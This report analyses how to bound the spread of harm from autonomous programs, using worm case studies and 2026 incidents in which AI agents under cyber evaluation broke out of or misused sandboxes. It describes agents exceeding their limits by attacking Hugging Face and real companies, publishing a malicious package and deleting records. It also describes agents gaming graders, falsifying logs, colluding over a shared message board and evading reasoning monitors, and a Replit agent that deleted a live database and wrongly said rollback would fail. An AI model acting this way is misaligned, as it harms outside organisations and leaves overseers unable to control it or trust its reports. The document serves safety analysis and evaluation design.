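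In RUSI's *Evaluating the National Cyber Force's 'Responsible Cyber Power in Practice'*, the analyst Erica Lonergan praises the Force's document for explaining the value of cyber operations more clearly than US strategy documents do, while recognising their limits. RUSI's *Cyber Effects Perspectives* argues that responsible use of cyber capabilities has become more important as states adopt them quickly, and notes the attention they have drawn in recent US military actions in Venezuela and Iran.

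### Whether a cyber weapon can discriminate

The law of war prohibits weapons that nobody could use in a discriminating way. Steven Bellovin, Susan Landau and Herbert Lin argue that cyber weapons don't belong in this category, though many people assume they do because early computer worms spread indiscriminately. In their view, a cyber weapon can discriminate if its user can direct it at a chosen target and it does little significant harm to anything else. They examine attacks on Estonia, Georgia, Sony and an Iranian nuclear plant, and find that none caused significant damage beyond its intended target.

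Four cases are enough to show that a contained attack is possible, but too few to show how often attackers manage one. The cases themselves are also disputed. Larsson writes of the "considerable civilian impact" of the spread of Stuxnet, the worm used in Iran.

Bellovin, Landau and Lin say that a precise cyberattack usually requires much more intelligence than a physical one, especially about indirect dependencies. In one of their examples, an attacker disables a foreign ministry's mail server without realising that the health ministry relies on it too. An attacker can watch neighbouring systems for signs of harm and stop in time only if someone has identified them as neighbours.

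They also point out that damaging a system can do more harm to the systems that depend on it than destroying it. Programmers often prepare for a lost connection, so a dependent system may switch to a backup when one occurs. If the damaged system keeps sending corrupted data, the dependent system may accept it and act on it. An estimate based only on whether each system is up or down would wrongly rank the lost connection as more harmful than the corrupted data.

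One remedy Bellovin, Landau and Lin consider is a machine-readable mark for protected systems, comparable to the red cross on a hospital roof. They see several problems with it, including that an army could put the mark on its own computers and that a public list of protected systems could reveal the military systems connected to them. The ICRC has since been developing a digital emblem of this kind.

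In *A Peer Review of the Latest Bellovin Paper on Cyber Weapons*, Aitel (2016) objected that a draft of the Bellovin paper used "cyber weapon" for both spying and attack tools, which he thought caused difficulties throughout. The distinction matters for any estimate of damage because a spying tool may copy a great deal of private data while every system continues to run normally. The published version gives the two uses separate names but still covers both.

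Other writers think the fear of spillover is overdone. In War on the Rocks, Joshua Rovner describes work with the computer scientist Tyler Moore and suggests that concerns about unintended consequences may be exaggerated and that the effects may be temporary. The Irregular Warfare Initiative says experience so far points to limited unintended harm, although it also discusses NotPetya, an attack that reportedly harmed Russia, the country behind it.

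This record is weaker evidence than it looks. The Irregular Warfare Initiative also notes that the risk of spillover makes governments wary of offensive operations. If planners tend to drop the most dangerous operations, as the Pentagon did with a planned attack on Iraq's banks, those that go ahead are the safer ones, and their results are little guide to what would happen without that caution.

### Estimation models that nobody has tested

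Researchers have proposed several ways to fill the gap in the doctrine. According to Larsson, two groups divide the effects of an operation into dimensions, such as how long they last and how far they spread, and rate each from better to worse. Others use probabilities and machine learning to judge whether the expected harm is proportionate. Romanosky and Goldman suggest a short series of questions, one of which requires the planner to make a new estimate of the effects on data and computer systems. Larsson objects that answering this question would take a model far larger than the rest of the procedure.

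Few if any of these models have been tested in simulation or against real events. Larsson suggests running two or more of them on the same scenarios and comparing the results, and notes that open datasets of past cyber operations already exist. The definitions would need attention first, because the review found only three attempts to classify the types and causes of cyber collateral damage, and they differ noticeably.

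Larsson discusses AI mainly as an aid to planners and warns that it could make a weak estimate look stronger. In one proposed system, a person rates the potential for collateral damage as low, medium or high, and the software works from that rating. The result may seem credible because advanced technology produced it, even though the person made the most important judgement when entering the data.

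Larsson also wants national doctrines to require an estimate before each cyber operation and an assessment of the actual collateral damage afterwards. US forces already carry out such assessments after physical attacks. Comparing the two figures over many operations would show whether the estimates tend to be too low. Secrecy is a serious obstacle, since the organisations that hold both figures rarely acknowledge that an operation took place.

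## Case reports: worms and cyber weapons that spread beyond their targets

Governments rarely publish how much damage they expected a cyber operation to do, but some programs have spread so widely that outsiders could work out much of what their makers intended. Four well-documented examples are the Morris worm (1988), Welchia (2003), Stuxnet (2010) and NotPetya (2017). All four are worms, which *The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) defines as programs that run independently and can copy themselves in full to other machines. Each acted without supervision on computers that other people depended on, though none was an AI agent.

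### The Morris worm

In autumn 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, wrote a program to spread across the internet, which then connected about 60,000 computers. Accounts of his purpose differ, but none of the purposes they give required any damage. The Second Circuit's *United States v. Morris* (1991), the appeal ruling that upheld his conviction, states that he wanted to demonstrate how weak network security was. The FBI's *The Morris Worm* says a friend told *The New York Times* that the program was a harmless experiment. The Computer History Museum's *Robert T. Morris* reports that he apologised in 2008 and said he had wanted to estimate the internet's size.

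Morris built several limits into the worm. It was supposed to use little computing time, and it disappeared from a computer that shut down. Before copying itself to a computer, it checked whether a copy was already there. But Morris worried that programmers would block the worm by making their computers falsely report a copy, so he had it copy itself anyway every seventh time it received such a report.

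A computer that reports a copy $n$ times therefore ends up with about

$$1 + \frac{n}{7}$$

copies, or 11 after 70 reports. Each extra copy also contacts other computers, which makes $n$ grow faster everywhere. Morris had underestimated how often this would happen. The shutdown rule came too late to help, because computers typically shut down only once every week or two and the worm overloaded them within hours.

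The worm destroyed no files, but some machines ran so many copies of it that they could do nothing else. Press accounts said it infected about 6,000 computers. According to *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, this figure reportedly began with MIT's estimate that 10% of its own machines were infected. Someone then applied that percentage to the whole internet, although the share of vulnerable machines varied between sites. A Harvard researcher who questioned users put the number between 1,000 and 3,000. Nobody was responsible for an official count. In *Information Security*, GAO official Dacey (2003) told Congress without any caveat that the worm had halted 10% of connected systems.

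The cost is equally uncertain. The Harvard researcher estimated it at between $100,000 and $10 million. Virus Bulletin's *Morris Sentenced* gives two estimates, $96 million from an industry association and $200,000 from Spafford, and says most knowledgeable observers accepted Spafford's. Spafford's figure looks too low, since two government laboratories alone reported losses of $172,500 to GAO.

University programmers stopped the worm. A group at Berkeley published the first countermeasures within about 12 hours, and most sites were clean two days after the release. Morris and a friend had sent anonymous instructions for killing the worm, but the message arrived too late because the worm had clogged the network. Many sites disconnected from the network to protect themselves, which also slowed the spread of the fixes.

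*With Microscope and Tweezers*, a technical study of the worm, cites computer logs that show Morris testing a way into other computers from 19 October, two weeks before the release. It describes no trials of the limit on copies. Cornell's inquiry found "reckless disregard" of the probable consequences, according to *Cornell Panel Concludes Morris Responsible For Computer Worm* (Meredith, 1989). The Second Circuit held that prosecutors had to prove he meant to access the computers without authorisation, but not that he meant to do damage.

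### Welchia

Welchia, also called Nachi, is the closest precedent for well-meant automation that goes wrong. It appeared on 18 August 2003, a week after the Blaster worm. On each computer it reached, it removed Blaster and tried to install Microsoft's patch for the flaw that Blaster used. The security company F-Secure notes that the patching did not always succeed.

F-Secure also says that only one copy of the worm could be active on a computer, and that the worm would stop working when the computer's clock reached 2004. Neither limit covered the total traffic from many computers. For example, if 10,000 PCs share a company's network and the one copy on each sends 0.1 megabits per second, together they send 1,000 megabits per second, ten times what a 100-megabit connection can carry.

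Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003) reports that the worm brought web services on 50,000 US Navy PCs nearly to a standstill. The Navy already had Microsoft's patch but was still testing it because earlier patches had caused problems. It had planned to install the patch that same week, and Captain Chris Christopher, a Navy official, later wished it had done so two days earlier. Testing a patch before installing it reduces the risk of a bad patch but leaves computers vulnerable for longer. Welchia, by contrast, patched computers as fast as it could reach them, without a trial group or the owners' permission.

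The Department of Veterans Affairs had ordered its staff to install the patch in mid-July, but many of its systems still lacked it a month later (Nextgov, 2003, *Attack of the worms*). Blaster and Welchia together disrupted the department's network for two days (Nextgov, 2004, *Plugging security holes*). In late September, Welchia temporarily crippled the State Department's system for screening visa applicants (Naraine, 2003, *Welchia Hits State Department Computers*). The total number of infected computers is unclear. In a message to other network operators, Van Dussen could only guess at thousands or perhaps millions (2004, *Nachi/Welchia Aftermath*). There is no reliable figure for the overall cost.

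Antivirus updates and blocked traffic contained Welchia on particular networks, but its stop date ended most infections. Van Dussen estimated that people had cleaned only 20–30% of infected computers by January 2004, and that the worm removed itself from the rest when they restarted. Lewinski (2004), another operator, wrote that Welchia made up about half of all incoming traffic flows until it expired. Blaster, which had no stop date, was still infecting computers a year after its release.

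This limit held, but it capped only how long the damage could last, at four and a half months, and not how bad it could get. The SANS Internet Storm Center's *quiet holiday weekend* warned that Welchia's disappearance might let Blaster return. The limit also applied only to the version that contained it, and Virus Bulletin announced a new version of Welchia in the same piece that reported that the cutoff had worked.

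### Stuxnet

Stuxnet damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Press reports attribute the worm to the United States and Israel, but neither government has officially acknowledged it, so analysts have to infer its intended limits from its code. The security company Symantec published the main technical report in 2011.

Stuxnet's limit on damage was unusually precise. According to Symantec, its destructive code activated only when it found a particular type of industrial controller connected to at least 33 motor drives, made by either of two manufacturers and running within a set range of speeds. A computer in an office or an ordinary factory would not meet these conditions. Stuxnet's makers also tried to limit its spread. A copy on a removable drive deleted itself after infecting three computers, and the worm was programmed to stop spreading on 24 June 2012.

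Stuxnet's limit on damage apparently held, although the worm spread far beyond Natanz. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that Stuxnet may have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges there, and there is no confirmed case of physical damage anywhere else. By the end of September 2010, Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, roughly 60% of them in Iran and the rest in more than 150 countries. The oil company Chevron later said that Stuxnet had reached its network but done no harm.

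A limit of three computers per copy sounds strict, but it does not limit the total if each new computer can pass the worm on. If one computer infects three others, and each of those infects three more, the total after ten rounds is

$$1 + 3 + 3^2 + \dots + 3^{10} = 88{,}573$$

The real worm spread less regularly than this, and the limit of three did not apply to all of its routes. But even if perfectly enforced, such a limit would restrict only each step of the spread.

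An antivirus company in Belarus discovered Stuxnet in June 2010, two years before the worm was programmed to stop spreading. Antivirus updates and software patches then reduced its spread. Nobody has published a reliable total for the cleanup cost, and experts disagree about whether an infection counts as collateral damage when the computer keeps working.

Stuxnet is the only one of the four with reports of realistic tests. *The New York Times* reported in 2011 that Israel had tried the worm on centrifuges nearly identical to Iran's, and in 2012 that the United States had also tested it on copies of the equipment. These reports describe tests of whether the worm could wreck the machines, but no test of how far it would spread on a copy of the office and contractor networks around the plant.

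According to the 2012 report, American officials blamed the escape on a programming error that kept the worm from detecting that it had left Natanz on an engineer's computer. Symantec's data suggest a different explanation. Symantec traced about 12,000 infections to five organisations in Iran, which the security company Kaspersky later identified as industrial firms outside the plant. If this is right, the worm's makers released it outside Natanz and intended it to reach the plant by spreading between companies.

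### NotPetya

On 27 June 2017, NotPetya began making computers across Ukraine unusable. It displayed a ransom demand, but paying did not bring the data back. In February 2018, the US and British governments attributed it to the Russian military, which Russia denies. Britain said the main targets were Ukraine's financial, energy and government sectors.

If anything limited NotPetya to Ukraine, it was the choice of first victims, who used an accounting program common among companies that pay tax there. The security company ESET found that the attackers could tell from official registration numbers which organisation had each copy of the program, so they could have chosen their victims one by one. But no published analysis has found that NotPetya itself checked which country or organisation it was in. It did check for an earlier copy of itself, much as the Morris worm did, and defenders used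 this check to protect individual computers.

Many of the first victims were branches of international companies whose networks extended beyond Ukraine. On the first day, Microsoft detected NotPetya on more than 12,500 computers in Ukraine and on others in 64 more countries. This count was far from complete. The Danish shipping company Maersk alone had to reinstall about 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers, its chairman said in January 2018, though they may not all have been infected.

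The White House said NotPetya caused "billions of dollars in damage" and called it "reckless and indiscriminate", a serious charge because the law of war forbids indiscriminate attacks. The usual figure of $10 billion comes from a White House assessment, which former homeland security adviser Tom Bossert confirmed to *Wired* in 2018. Nobody has published the calculation behind it. Company figures are firmer. Maersk reported a loss of $250–300 million in its annual report, and three American victims, including a hospital group, together lost nearly $1 billion, according to a 2020 US indictment.

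NotPetya had no reported stop date. It slowed partly because it disabled the computers it needed to spread, and partly because companies disconnected their networks. Recovery depended on backups. *Wired* reported that Maersk's copies of the directory that controls access to its network were meant to back one another up, but NotPetya wiped all of them except one in Ghana, which a power cut had taken offline. A test that restored one copy from another would have succeeded, because the arrangement would fail only if malware could reach all the copies at once.

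### Limits on damage and limits on spread

The total harm from a program that reaches $N$ computers can be written as

$$H = N h + C(N)$$

where $h$ is the average harm to each computer and $C(N)$ is the extra harm that arises only because many computers are affected together, such as a clogged network. Stuxnet's makers kept $h$ close to zero outside the target. If cleaning one computer took half an hour, though, 100,000 infections would still cost 50,000 hours of work. Welchia had a small $h$ too, since it left many computers better protected than before, and nearly all its harm was in $C(N)$. With NotPetya, both $h$ and $N$ were large.

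The known limits in these programs restricted the number of copies on one computer, the number of computers per step, the date or the type of target, but none set a maximum for $N$. This matters even for agents that never copy themselves, because other systems can copy what they produce. An agent may be limited to publishing one file a day, but if that file goes into a shared package store, other people determine how many computers run it. In one of the AI evaluation incidents of 2026, a package ran on 15 systems.

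### Limits inside the acting program

The makers put nearly all of these limits inside the worms, so a mistake in the worm could also disable the limit. Morris weakened his check because he wanted the worm to survive, and nothing outside the worm enforced the original limit. Limits written into an agent's instructions have the same weakness, unlike limits enforced by a gateway or permission system that the agent can't change.

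Welchia's built-in stop date did work, removing more copies of the worm than the people trying to clean them up did. The date did not depend on an estimate of how the worm would behave, whereas Morris's one-in-seven rule depended on a guess about reinfection. A built-in expiry date is therefore worth having as a supplement to an external limit. External controls had drawbacks in these cases. Disconnecting a network stopped the worm from spreading but also blocked the fixes, so an operator who plans to stop an agent this way needs a separate channel for repairs.

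There is no public evidence that anyone tested any of the four on a realistic copy of the wider network before release. Testing on a small isolated network might have revealed the Morris worm's error, because copies would have built up on each machine there too. It would have been less likely to reveal Welchia's, because ten computers can download a patch at the same time without causing trouble.

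### What four famous failures leave out

These cases are famous because they went wrong, so we can't tell from them how often such limits fail. Four failures would be a rate of 80% if only five such programs had ever run, but 0.4% if 1,000 had. A program that stayed within its bounds would probably have left no public report, especially if a government made it. Some failures also stay hidden. Dacey cites an estimate by the head of CERT/CC, a US centre that collects reports of security incidents, that as many as 80% of incidents go unreported.

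The four worms were also harder to control than most agents in some ways. All of them entered computers without permission, and their makers had reasons to stay hidden, so the makers could not openly monitor them or ask the computers' owners for help. A company that runs an agent on its own systems can record each action, revoke the agent's credentials and warn everyone affected. However, a worm's makers fix its actions in advance, which nobody does for an agent.

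## Case reports: AI evaluations that reached outside systems in 2026

In 2026, AI agents under evaluation at several organisations broke into real computer systems outside their tests, or tried to. Most were doing a hacking challenge, in which an agent attacks a practice system to retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. To measure the agents' full abilities, the testers had switched off filters that normally block such work, but intended them to attack only the practice systems. These are the best-documented public cases of AI agents exceeding a limit, although an agent told to hack differs from one told to install updates.

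### OpenAI's shared package store

OpenAI describes the largest case in a technical report of 26 August. The company was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can turn a flaw in a program into a working attack. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, in its own sandbox without direct internet access. But agents sometimes need to install software, so the sandboxes connected to an internal package store that downloaded packages from the internet for them.

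The store linked sandboxes that were otherwise separate. On 12 May, an agent in a training run left a note there asking for a missing file, and other agents soon found such notes and added their own. They shared a credential that let them write to the store, so they did not have to bypass any barrier to do this. By 26 May, agents had also exploited a flaw in the store to reach the internet, and a month later they obtained administrator rights over the store. They used the store so heavily that it stopped working late on 4 July.

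OpenAI took the store offline, rebuilt it, removed the shared credential and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. Soon after midnight the agents were back on the internet. On 9 July, OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent that tried to connect directly, but the agent then connected through the store and could reach everything the store could reach.

Some agents guessed that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might hold material about their tasks. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran commands on 41 of its production workers, which process datasets for its users, and took full control of at least one underlying machine. They had administrator-level access to several clusters of machines within 13 hours of first running code on a worker. They downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for databases, cloud accounts and the company's messaging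 system. OpenAI (2026) added in updates to its first disclosure that the agents entered four accounts on four other services and used two of them in the attack.

OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it had tested and validated the sandbox beforehand. Those tests did not reveal the flaws in the package store, which were unknown at the time.

### Alerts that did not stop the evaluations

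OpenAI noticed signs of trouble three times before the attack on Hugging Face. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and found cases of forbidden internet access, but the leaders of the July response did not realise how important the agents' messages were. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Staff correctly traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using the store to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network, but the on-call staff advised that the run could continue. On 5 July, after the outage, staff discovered that someone had gained administrator control of the store, yet the evaluations were running again two days later.

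Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack on its systems and announced it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible. An alert on 19 July about OpenAI's internal systems led staff to investigate, and on 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials after the attack.

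Staff also acted more slowly than the agents on 19 July. The alert came at 12:03 UTC. By 14:43, agents were reading 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from OpenAI's cloud systems, and at 15:59 they gained full control of a machine beneath their container. Staff began stopping the evaluations at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert.

OpenAI now expects staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If the 19 July alert had triggered that rule immediately, staff would have paused the activity at about 12:33, before the agents read the secrets.

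OpenAI also says that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. Its monitors did not cover these evaluations at the time. The claim may overstate how early the monitoring would catch future incidents, since OpenAI improved it using hindsight from this one.

### The METR and Redwood investigation

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and the research group Redwood Research sent three people to OpenAI for a total of six days and published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI's experiments had started tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the main message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

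Impossible tasks were an important cause. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. These made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board, so an unsolved task came up, on average, about 47 times as often as a solved one.

Many agents with such tasks tried to fool the automated grader instead. They could already produce the right flag but believed the grader would also check how they had obtained it. METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked, whereas OpenAI had said in its first disclosure that they wanted the test solutions. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check how the flag was obtained, so the attack did not raise their scores.

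METR believes that a single agent of similar ability, even running for a long time, probably could not have achieved some of the results. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. A laboratory test of one agent in one sandbox would miss this kind of cooperation.

Nearly all of the investigation's data came from 7 to 13 July, and the agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards, the extent of the compromise and OpenAI's response from the investigation. The investigators could not query the main model involved, a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI supplied the data and could remove non-public information from the report. METR states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions.

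The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, so they relied on AI agents to read them. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also one of the two models in the attack. METR found errors in the agents' work and could not rule out that the agents had deliberately misled the investigators.

The records were not fully reliable either, because agents had falsified the recorded output of some commands in about 7% of the transcripts. METR found only small, obvious trials of this, but more skilful falsification would be harder to spot. OpenAI says no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two accounts are compatible only if those logs differ from the transcripts METR received. Anyone who relies on an agent's logs to verify a limit therefore needs to know whether the agent could alter them.

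### Anthropic's unchecked internet connection

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases among its own models. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic describes a review of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. The review found three incidents across six runs, all in evaluation environments belonging to Irregular, an outside testing company. Anthropic had told the models in its prompts that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open. Neither company had noticed, and Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between them.

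In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target and attacked a real company with the same name. It took credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. In all four runs, the model recognised in its written reasoning that the company was real, but continued. The September assessment by Anthropic (2026) adds that the model deleted records, which the July account had not mentioned. Deletion matters for a blast-radius limit because the company may be unable to restore the records.

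Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company that routinely installs new packages to scan them for malware. The model obtained credentials belonging to the company and used them to enter the company's database, though it had no information that the company existed when it published the package.

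As with the early worms, nothing limited in advance how many systems would run the package. PyPI's automated security removed it, which ended the spread. At the same rate, 360 systems would have run it in a full day.

The third incident involved an internal research model that could not reach its target. It scanned about 9,000 systems and broke into one company's application, then stopped after concluding that the company was real. Anthropic was at first somewhat encouraged by this. When it later reran the model from points in the same transcript, the model continued the attack in most reruns.

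The affected organisations had not reported the activity, and the two that Anthropic had managed to contact by the end of July had not detected it. A lack of complaints from outsiders would therefore have been poor evidence that the limit was holding.

### The fourth incident

In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems. Anthropic's first review missed the incident. The review relied on an AI agent to search the records, and it overlooked a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. Staff came across those transcripts in August while gathering material for METR.

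Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

A method that biologists use to count wild animals can help interpret this result. If two independent searches find $n_1$ and $n_2$ cases, and $m$ cases appear in both, the estimated total is

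$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

Here that gives 3 × 4 / 3 = 4, which would mean that no incidents remain to be found. But the searches were not independent, because Anthropic knew about all four incidents before the second search and both searches relied on AI to judge the transcripts. If the AI reviewers tend to misread a certain kind of incident, both searches could miss it.

Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run. They caught the other incidents but missed the one with the malicious package, because Mythos 5's repeated statements that everything was simulated misled the monitor. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught the behaviour reliably. Review after the fact is still worth doing because it uncovered incidents that nobody had noticed for months, but a clean result doesn't establish that no incident occurred.

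### Internet access granted on purpose at AISI

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of one challenge with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. No agent escaped its sandbox, since the internet connection was part of the test.

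Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two in a single run. Going by these figures, Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35 (3%). These failure rates are unreliable because one agent carried out most of the activity, and later agents found and reused accounts and files that an earlier one had left online.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that several attempts came close to succeeding and that human vigilance stopped them. The small amount of damage is therefore evidence of other people's caution, which AISI can't count on next time.

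AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. Staff stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran.

AISI had accepted the risk of internet access for earlier models and says it did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved. It also had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because it was unclear whether models with safety training needed to be told. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules. In others, the agent broke the rules even though it had everything it needed.

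### The reports about Meta and Moonshot

Meta has confirmed part of what the press reported. According to Shepparton News, Meta said that a misconfiguration by Irregular gave one of its models internet access and that the model exploited a vulnerability in a third-party service. SiliconANGLE's *Meta’s Muse Spark 1.1 hacked an external organization during cybersecurity test* (2026) notes that Meta did not name the model. Mann identified it in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* and also reported that it had changed the other company's internal systems. That last detail comes from a single unnamed person, so the extent of the damage is uncertain.

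Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI compromised outside organisations during Irregular's tests. The OpenAI case was separate from the Hugging Face attack. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular acknowledges that it unintentionally made internet access available, but it rejects the term "sandbox escape". All three developers depended on the same supplier's configuration, though each may have seen its evaluation as a separate risk.

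The Next Web (2026) reports that the security company Frontier Security mistakenly left outbound internet access open while testing Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model downloaded the test's answers from a public website and attacked nobody. It used a path that was already open, though several outlets called this an escape. The account comes from Frontier Security. Moonshot did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chinese Startup Moonshot’s AI Model Breaks Out of Testing Environment, Researchers Say*.

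### Different causes, different tests

The table compares the three cases for which the responsible organisation has published a detailed account.

| Case | Why the limit failed | What the testers had not established | Time until the testers noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Agents broke the isolation through the package store | That the store could withstand an attack by the agents using it | 8 days from the first command on Hugging Face's systems to the alert that exposed it |
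| Anthropic | The internet connection was open | That the sandbox was sealed | About 3 months for the earliest of the first three incidents, 7 for the fourth |
| AISI | Agents misused access that AISI had granted | That the agents would leave outsiders alone without being told | 3 days |

A single attempt to connect to an outside website from inside the sandbox would probably have revealed the open connections at Irregular and Frontier Security. Testing OpenAI's isolation was much harder because it required finding previously unknown flaws. The container benchmark by Marchand and colleagues doesn't test for these, because it uses only known weaknesses. In AISI's case, a network test would have found the connection working as intended. AISI lacked a statement of what the agents were allowed to do with that connection, and monitoring that could enforce it.

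The causes also overlap. Tasks that agents could not complete, or believed they could not, contributed to incidents at all three organisations. Anthropic acknowledges that none of its four prompts stated which systems were in scope.

Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, also distinguishes between these failures, but argues in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that they all involved a lack of monitoring. This fits Anthropic and AISI well but OpenAI less well, because its monitoring raised an alert two weeks before the attack and staff let the evaluation continue.

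### Operational failure or misaligned behaviour

One reading of these incidents is that people set up the tests badly. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, which is how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. The models had instructions to attack and a false assurance that nothing around them was real. Irregular gave a similar explanation. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She worries that talk of AI "going rogue" obscures the human decisions behind the incidents.

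The other reading is that the models behaved badly even allowing for the poor set-up. OpenAI calls its agents' behaviour misaligned. Some agents noted in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised and then did it, while others refused to take part. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, told Scientific American that similar behaviour by models from several developers suggests a stubborn problem.

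Anthropic moved towards this second view in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), where it blamed both its operational security and the models' behaviour. By September, it had concluded that it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed. Researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript and added clearer signs that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often, but its behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic calls the two underlying problems biased reasoning and recklessness. It found no sign that the models had goals beyond their tasks or tried to hide what they had done, and it could not identify a single root cause.

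AISI's evidence is mixed, and it can't yet say when its agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

The two readings are compatible. In Bouke's formula, $e = a \cdot b$, the model's behaviour determines $a$, the chance of an attempt, and the set-up largely determines $b$, the chance that the attempt succeeds. With an open internet connection, $b$ is 1, so $e$ depends only on the model's behaviour. In Anthropic's simulation of the package incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%.

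If those figures carried over to real use, a boundary that failed once in 100 attempts would reduce the newer models' rate from 30% to 0.3% and Mythos 5's rate to 0.8%, so sealing the sandbox would help far more than switching models. But the figures may not carry over, because the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. $b$ is also not fixed. OpenAI's persistent agents searched for flaws and shared what they found, which made the boundary more likely to fail for all of them.

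The set-up can also change $a$. OpenAI found that agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software of its public product. This supports the operational reading, but it also means much of the agents' restraint depended on instructions rather than on any barrier.

A blast-radius limit has to hold whether an agent misjudges its situation or knowingly ignores a rule, because the owner of a shared system can't tell in advance which will happen, and the damage may be the same.

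### What the organisations now say they must test

OpenAI writes, "It is not enough to establish security guarantees and invariants once." An invariant is a property that should always hold, such as "no sandbox can reach the internet". OpenAI wants organisations to have their own AI agents continuously try to break these properties, because several small, seemingly unrelated changes can together open a gap. Its own timeline supports this. On 6 July, hours after the rebuilt package store came online, three attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed, but another succeeded less than two days later. A tester who had checked only the first three attempts would have concluded that the repair had worked.

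OpenAI is also developing a way to stop all evaluations of a given type at once. Six days after it tried to shut down every workload that used the research model's family, it found another version still running. A stop control therefore needs its own test, which should include finding every running copy.

Anthropic admits that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence. It now asks outside evaluators to verify the sandbox's configuration before every evaluation, to confirm that each task has a solution, and to have the model under test first try to escape under close supervision and without internet access. Evaluators should state the scope in the prompt as an instruction, such as "You should not access the internet", because a claim that there is no internet may be false. A live monitor that has been given the scope should end any run that violates it.

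AISI is introducing live monitoring too, along with finer network controls and checks that agents can solve each task by the intended route. It will now require staff to justify internet access for each evaluation. Irregular maintains that full testing of cyber abilities requires internet access (Johnson, 2026, *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*). If so, some evaluations will have to rely on monitoring and a clear scope instead of a sealed sandbox.

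Anthropic recommends running the trial escapes at length, because evaluators may run the same evaluation thousands of times. Even long trials would have to include many agents working at once to reveal the kind of cooperation OpenAI's agents developed.

These measures mostly concern whether an agent can get out and how quickly someone would stop it. None of the three organisations has published a limit on the damage an evaluation may cause, such as a maximum number of outside systems affected or length of outage. An evaluator could pass every proposed check and still not know how many computers would run a package that an agent published.

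## Deployed agents: incident counts, usage data and interviews

Most agents write code, organize files and maintain databases, and never take a hacking test. Outsiders usually learn of their mistakes only when an annoyed user or a journalist describes them. These accounts reflect ordinary use more closely than the evaluations of 2026 do, but most are short and hard to check.

### Damage to live systems

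In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin reported on X that Replit's coding agent had deleted his live database, although he had ordered a freeze on changes. The agent told him that a rollback would not work, but he tried one and it did. Replit's chief executive apologised and promised to separate customers' live databases from their development databases. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) cites the case as one that first came to light on X and led Replit to update its agent.

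The freeze was only an instruction. The agent still had permission to delete, so nothing enforced the freeze. A tester could have discovered this by putting a dummy table in the live database and trying to delete it from the agent's account. Restoring the table would have tested the rollback too.

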